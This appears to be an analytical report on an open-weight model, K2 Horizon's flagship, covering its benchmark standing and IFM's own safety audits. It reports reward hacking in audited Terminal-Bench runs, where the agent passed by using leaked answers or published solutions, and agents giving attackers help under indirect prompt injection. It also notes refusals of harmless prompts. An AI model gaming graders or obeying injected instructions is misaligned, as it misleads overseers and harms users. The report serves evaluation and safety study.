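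IFM's training tasks resemble four tests (GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience) that made up 54% of the launch index. Any gain from practice with the format would raise both IFM's scores and the outside scores, so the two would still agree. The close match between 47.8 and 47 is therefore good evidence that IFM reported its results honestly, but much weaker evidence that the flagship would do as well on unfamiliar work.

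Private tests make it harder for leaked answers to inflate a score. Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3, expressly to prevent gaming. A model that owed its score to memorised answers should lose more points than others when that share rises. The flagship lost 16 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 17, so the comparison shows no sign of memorisation. This is weak evidence, however, because the tests became harder at the same time.

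### Tokens, speed and cost

The flagship generated 130 million tokens to complete the index in October, slightly fewer than the median of 140 million for large open-weight models, so its score did not come from unusually long reasoning.

The model's output was fast, but it took 17.4 seconds to start, compared with a median of 2.2 seconds for its class. Only one provider offered the model at the time, so the delay may be due more to that provider's servers than to the model. Someone running it privately could get a very different figure.

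The listed cost of $0.00 per task isn't informative, because the provider charged nothing. At the median output price for large open-weight models, $1.15 per million tokens, the 130 million output tokens would cost about $150. Input tokens would add to that, and agent tasks often involve far more input than output.

### Other outside evidence

Several websites list benchmark results for the flagship, but most aren't new. For example, all seven scores on LLM Reference match IFM's own. The site ranks the flagship 41st of 50 models on SWE-bench Pro. That rank probably understates the model's ability, because some rivals' scores may come from runs with internet access.

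SGLang's developers ran a full mathematics benchmark on the flagship, mainly to check that their serving software worked. There appear to be no studies of how people use the model in real work, and no large set of blind votes comparing its answers with other models'. Such evidence would be useful because the flagship's training closely resembles several of the tests.

### Standing among all models

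As of December 2026, the current Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.1, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis has removed five of the tests used for the launch score (GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, SciCode, AA-LCR and GPQA Diamond) and replaced the other four with newer versions or harder selections.

The flagship's most likely score on this index is 18. ApX listed that score in late November, with a rank of 151st, and credited Artificial Analysis but didn't name the index version. The score is too low for any earlier version, so it probably comes from version 5. It could also be an estimate, since Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis sometimes shows one while a full evaluation is pending. When he updated his own collection in early November, only 15 of its 110 models had a version 5 total.

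On the same index, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The clearest comparison with OpenAI is on version 4.3 of the index, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 53, and K2 Horizon 375B was 22 points behind.

Low totals are common on version 5. Mistral Large 4, a new model with a trillion parameters, scores 26.0 in total, and Raschka calculates averages of only 18.9 for its coding tests and 13.0 for its science tests. Science was already the flagship's main weakness, and version 5 gives it more weight. The flagship also can't read images, so it gets only the text in GDP.pdf, while models that can read images also get the page images.

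If the score of 18 is right, about a third of it probably comes from AA-Omniscience. The flagship's earlier results on that test would contribute 6.0 points, including 3.7 for not giving wrong answers.

### Standing among open-weight models

Version 4.3 gives the best-documented ranking of open-weight models that includes the flagship. Artificial Analysis put GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at the top in September:

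| Open-weight model | Score on version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 |
| **Flagship** | **31** |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 26 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 |

The score for Kimi K3 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Grok 4.3*. Counting GLM-5.3, at least five open-weight models were ahead of K2 Horizon 375B, so it ranked sixth at best. It probably ranked lower, because GLM 5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B had also beaten it on the launch version, with 53 and 52 points.

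In October, the median score for what Artificial Analysis classes as large open-weight models, those with more than 150 billion parameters, was 18. The flagship scored 13 points higher. But that class includes older models, and the flagship was well behind the strongest recent ones.

K2 Horizon also has newer competitors. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 18 models in this size range that came out between 10 September and 23 November, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.4 and a same-sized successor to MiniMax-M3. Even some small models may now be ahead. Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters, scored 20 when it came out on 20 November, 2 points more than the flagship's probable score on version 5.

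### Standing among fully open models

The four model families ahead of the flagship on version 4.3 (GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) are all open-weight but not fully open.

The best-known fully open rivals are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American organisation. On 15 October, Artificial Analysis named NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading American open-weight model, with 26 points, so any Olmo model it had tested by then must have scored at least 5 points below the flagship K2 Horizon model. NVIDIA's models also scored lower than the flagship. They are close to fully open, since the company publishes much of its training data, including many of the datasets that IFM used.

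The flagship was therefore very probably the strongest fully open model in October. This is a smaller achievement than being first among open-weight models, because few organisations train models this large and publish the data. However, researchers who need to trace a model's behaviour back to its training cannot use the stronger open-weight models instead.

On 17 November, Marin, a project that develops its models in public, released a base model with 535 billion parameters. It uses 22.8 billion of them per token, almost the same as the flagship's 23.6 billion. If Marin's release is as complete as IFM's, the flagship was the largest fully open model for less than eleven weeks.

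Nobody can yet say whether Marin's model or IFM's flagship is better. Marin's is a base model with no post-training, so agent benchmarks would be unfair to it. The fair comparison would be with the flagship's checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which IFM has published.

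## Audits of reward hacking and safety

A benchmark score can mislead even when the developer reports it honestly. Automatic graders usually check only the result of a run, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, so they can miss reward hacking, where an agent gets that result through a loophole instead of doing the task. According to Terminal-Bench, the most common loophole is finding a solution on the internet.

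The problem also affects real work, because coding agents now write more code than developers can review, so developers rely on tests instead. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine the features, as real use would. An agent that aims only at the visible tests can pass them all and still deliver a program that fails in use.

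### The audit of the Terminal-Bench runs

*K2-Horizon* describes IFM's audit of the 712 runs behind the flagship's score of 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The grader had passed 500 of them. IFM used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the full trajectory of each passing run, along with the task, the reference solution and the grader's output, and to judge whether the agent had solved the task by its own reasoning or had exploited something in the test environment. IFM took this method from Artificial Analysis.

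Sol flagged 24 of the 500 passes, or 4.8%:

| What the agent relied on | Runs |
|---|---|
| Expected answers left in the task's setup files | 8 |
| The real fix, from the software project's public code | 5 |
| Correct results contained in other files supplied with the task | 5 |
| The benchmark's own published solution | 4 |
| A weakness in the tests | 2 |

In one of these runs, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found the benchmark's solution online and wrote "Jackpot!" The word appears in four of the 500 passes, and Sol flagged all four. In each, the agent still carried out the procedure itself but succeeded only because of the leaked information.

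Counting the 24 runs as failures lowers the flagship's score to 66.9%. IFM reports this figure in the audit but keeps 70.2% in its main comparison. Terminal-Bench gives such runs a score of zero on its version 2.0 leaderboard, so by that rule 66.9% is the better figure. The flagship would still rank second among the five open models, but its lead over MiniMax-M3 would shrink from 5.0 points to 1.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison could be unfair to the flagship because IFM audited only its own model, and the rivals' scores may also include reward hacking.

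The correction also brings IFM's results closer to the independent ones. Using 66.9% for Terminal-Bench lowers the score calculated from IFM's results on the launch version of the Intelligence Index from 47.8 to 47.3, which rounds to the 47 that Artificial Analysis published. Artificial Analysis may have counted such passes as failures, but a half-point difference could have other causes.

### How far the 4.8% can be trusted

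All 24 flagged passes come from 10 of the 89 tasks. On one task, the agent copied the real fix in five of its eight attempts. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many tasks have an answer the agent can access, and it could be much higher on another benchmark.

SWE-bench Pro is an obvious candidate for reward hacking because many of the real fixes are public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by the coding-software company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in most of its successful runs on that benchmark. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor restricted access to the internet and to the projects' history. The flagship had no internet access in IFM's own test. Cursor's result isn't comparable with the 4.8% because the benchmark and detection method were different.

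IFM's audit also leaves out the 212 failed runs, which would include any where the agent tried to cheat and failed. It therefore measures how much reward hacking raised the score, not how often the flagship attempts it.

The true number could be somewhat higher or lower than 24, because the judge, Sol, can make mistakes and IFM doesn't report having people check its verdicts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting reward hacking with human review and found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Some of IFM's cases are less clear, such as the use of files that came with the task.

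Reward hacking can also get into the training data. The last phase of fine-tuning used only trajectories with correct results, but a run that passed by cheating could look correct. The audit doesn't show whether the flagship learned any of its shortcuts from such runs.

### Harmful and harmless requests in chat

IFM tested chat safety with 88 tasks from 65 datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and OR-Bench. It drew up to 200 prompts for each task, 16,458 in total, and gave each model every prompt once. It compared the flagship with its predecessor, K2-V2, and with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two models that had generated much of the flagship's fine-tuning data.

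GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. On refusal tasks, it had to identify any harmful content in the answer before comparing it with the request. This helps avoid two common errors: marking a refusal as harmful because the question was sensitive, and marking a harmful answer as safe because it opens with a warning.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Ten of the tasks are harmless requests, and the model loses points for refusing them.

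| | Tasks | Flagship | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) | 20 | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 9 | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests | 10 | 0.800 | 0.637 |
| Average over all tasks | 88 | 0.901 | 0.901 |

The averages are equal, but K2-V2 resists attacks better and the flagship answers more harmless questions. If every task counts equally, K2-V2's leads in the first two rows are worth about 1.7 tasks and the flagship's lead in the third is worth about 1.6, so they nearly cancel out. A test with a different mix of jailbreaks and harmless requests could have favored either model. IFM warns against using either average to call one model safer.

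The flagship is best at refusing plainly harmful requests, where it averages 0.976 over 23 tasks and beats Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In conversations where a user works towards something harmful over several turns, it scores 0.970, just behind Kimi K3's 0.975.

The flagship does much worse when a request is not what it seems. On two sets of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, it answered only 47.5% and 50.5%. It also scored 0.760 on refusing to help with cyberattacks, and between 0.705 and 0.740 on several sets of jailbreaks and attempts to override its instructions. It needs to get better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because making it stricter or more lenient would not fix both problems. Kimi K3 did better than the flagship on harmless requests as well as on cybersecurity and privacy, which shows that a model can improve on both.

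These weaknesses are about equally large in all six K2 Horizon models, so IFM attributes them to the training method and expects that one fix could help the whole family. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the main cause, because the 32B and the 36B-A4B were trained without it. The shared training data is a more likely cause.

IFM also ran four tests about the United Arab Emirates. The flagship refused 99.5% of harmful requests involving subjects such as the country's government bodies, royal family or infrastructure, compared with 96.0% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On controversial questions, where the ideal is a balanced answer, it declined 12% and answered 71% with full neutrality. K2-V2 declined 29.5% but scored higher on neutrality, because a refusal automatically passes that part of the test. MBZUAI presents K2 Horizon as the work of national institutions, so an outside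 review of what these tests count as harmful or neutral would be especially useful.

### Harmful tasks for agents

IFM tested whether the model takes harmful actions when it works as an agent, using 311 tasks adapted from five public benchmarks (SafeArena, DecodingTrust-Agent, RedCode, AgentHarm and CUAHarm). In 194 tasks, the user openly asks for something harmful. In 40, the user's request is harmless, but a web page, file or tool result contains instructions from an attacker (indirect prompt injection). In another 20, the user moves towards a harmful goal in steps that each look plausible. The remaining 57 tasks are harmless.

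All models ran in the OpenCode harness inside isolated sandboxes. Except in the step-by-step tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the harm in each whole trajectory from 0 (no harmful help) to 3 (substantial or complete help). IFM's main measure is the share of runs rated below 2, in which the agent gave no help that an attacker could act on.

| Share of tasks (%) | Tasks | Flagship | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
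|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No usable harmful help** | | | | | |
| Open harmful requests | 194 | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 40 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Step-by-step requests | 20 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| All harmful tasks | 254 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| **Harmless tasks** | | | | | |
| Completed | 57 | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Refused | 57 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

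The flagship gave usable help in 106 of the 254 harmful tasks, compared with 72 for GLM 5.2. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with Kimi K3 is less certain, and the flagship helped about as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Indirect prompt injection is the most worrying weakness, because the victim is a user who asked for nothing wrong. The flagship gave the attacker usable help in 25 of 40 such tasks, and substantial or complete help in 22 of those. It refused outright only once, though refusal is a poor measure here because the best response is to ignore the attacker and finish the user's task. The other three models also did badly. GLM 5.2 did best, but with only 40 tasks its lead could be due to chance.

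The results for step-by-step requests don't support ranking the models. Human graders scored them under a stricter rule, which required the agent to refuse every harmful step, and IFM says the scores depend little on which model it tested.

The trade-off between safety and usefulness was small in these tests. GLM 5.2 was clearly the safest model and refused only one harmless task. It completed five fewer harmless tasks than the flagship, but at most one of those was because of a refusal. Kimi K3 did at least as well as the flagship in every row of the table. The flagship's perfect record on harmless tasks is consistent with its frequent refusals in chat, because the difficult chat prompts were chosen to test over-refusal, while these tasks are ordinary authorised work.

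A model can also look safe because it is less capable. The 32B model gave no usable help in 59.1% of the harmful tasks, about the same as the flagship, but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones. It probably tried some of the harmful tasks and failed, rather than refusing them.

### Recognising words better than actions

The flagship refused 84.3% of open requests in the general malicious use category, where the harmful purpose is usually stated in words. It refused only 30.0% of harmful tasks involving files, compared with 85.0% for GLM 5.2. It refused only 23.1% of harmful tasks that involved running malicious code, and the other models did about as badly.

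IFM calls this pattern "shallow safety". In its view, the flagship recognises the vocabulary of an attack better than actions that are harmful or that the user hasn't authorised. The results by category fit this explanation, but the categories also differ in difficulty and come from different benchmarks. A cleaner test would measure how often the flagship refuses the same harmful action when the wording varies from explicit to neutral.

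IFM considers the flagship suitable for chat if the operator tests it for the intended use and adds outside safeguards. For agent work, IFM recommends that a person approve consequential actions and that operators restrict what the agent can do with files and code. It says its results don't support letting the agent work unattended or with broad permissions, particularly when the agent reads untrusted content.

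That is a serious restriction for a model designed for long agent tasks, many of which involve web pages and other people's files. MBZUAI called the flagship "enterprise-ready" at launch, and IFM's model card from the next day has no safety results and no warning about prompt injection.

### Limits of IFM's own tests

IFM chose the tests, the judges and the settings, and no outside organisation appears to have published a safety or reward-hacking test of the flagship. Bias is still not an obvious problem in these results, since many of them reflect badly on the model. The larger concern is what the tests leave out:

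- Nobody adapted the attacks to the flagship's answers. A real attacker can try again after a refusal, so IFM says its scores are probably too optimistic.
- The chat judge graded only the final answer. The flagship also returns its reasoning as text, and harmful details there would not have counted.
- IFM didn't test whether the flagship could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also left out deception and persuasion.

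GPT-4o is also much older than the models it judged. It may have missed harm spread over many steps, and IFM doesn't report how often GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of human reviewers.

Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps, because the weights and IFM's evaluation software are public. They could rerun Terminal-Bench and have people review the runs that passed. They could also test the saved checkpoints to find out when in training the flagship became better or worse at resisting prompt injection.

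### Safety when anyone can change the model

IFM gives this kind of checking as one of its main reasons for openness. Hector Liu, who directs its Silicon Valley lab, said at launch that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". Eric Xing argued that progress depends on people being able to examine and improve AI systems, which they can't do if a company only sells access to them.

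The same openness makes the safety scores a limited guide to misuse. They all apply to the flagship as IFM released it, but the licence allows anyone to fine-tune the weights, which can weaken a model's refusals. No provider monitors private copies for abuse, and IFM can't recall the weights if someone finds a serious problem. IFM's discussion of its safety results doesn't address modified copies.

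The risk from a determined attacker with enough hardware therefore depends more on the flagship's abilities than on its refusal rate. The flagship's release probably added little to what such an attacker could already do, because GLM 5.2, which scored higher on most of IFM's tests, had been available for download since June. But those tests measure general abilities, and nobody can confirm this conclusion for areas such as biological weapons without tests of dangerous abilities.
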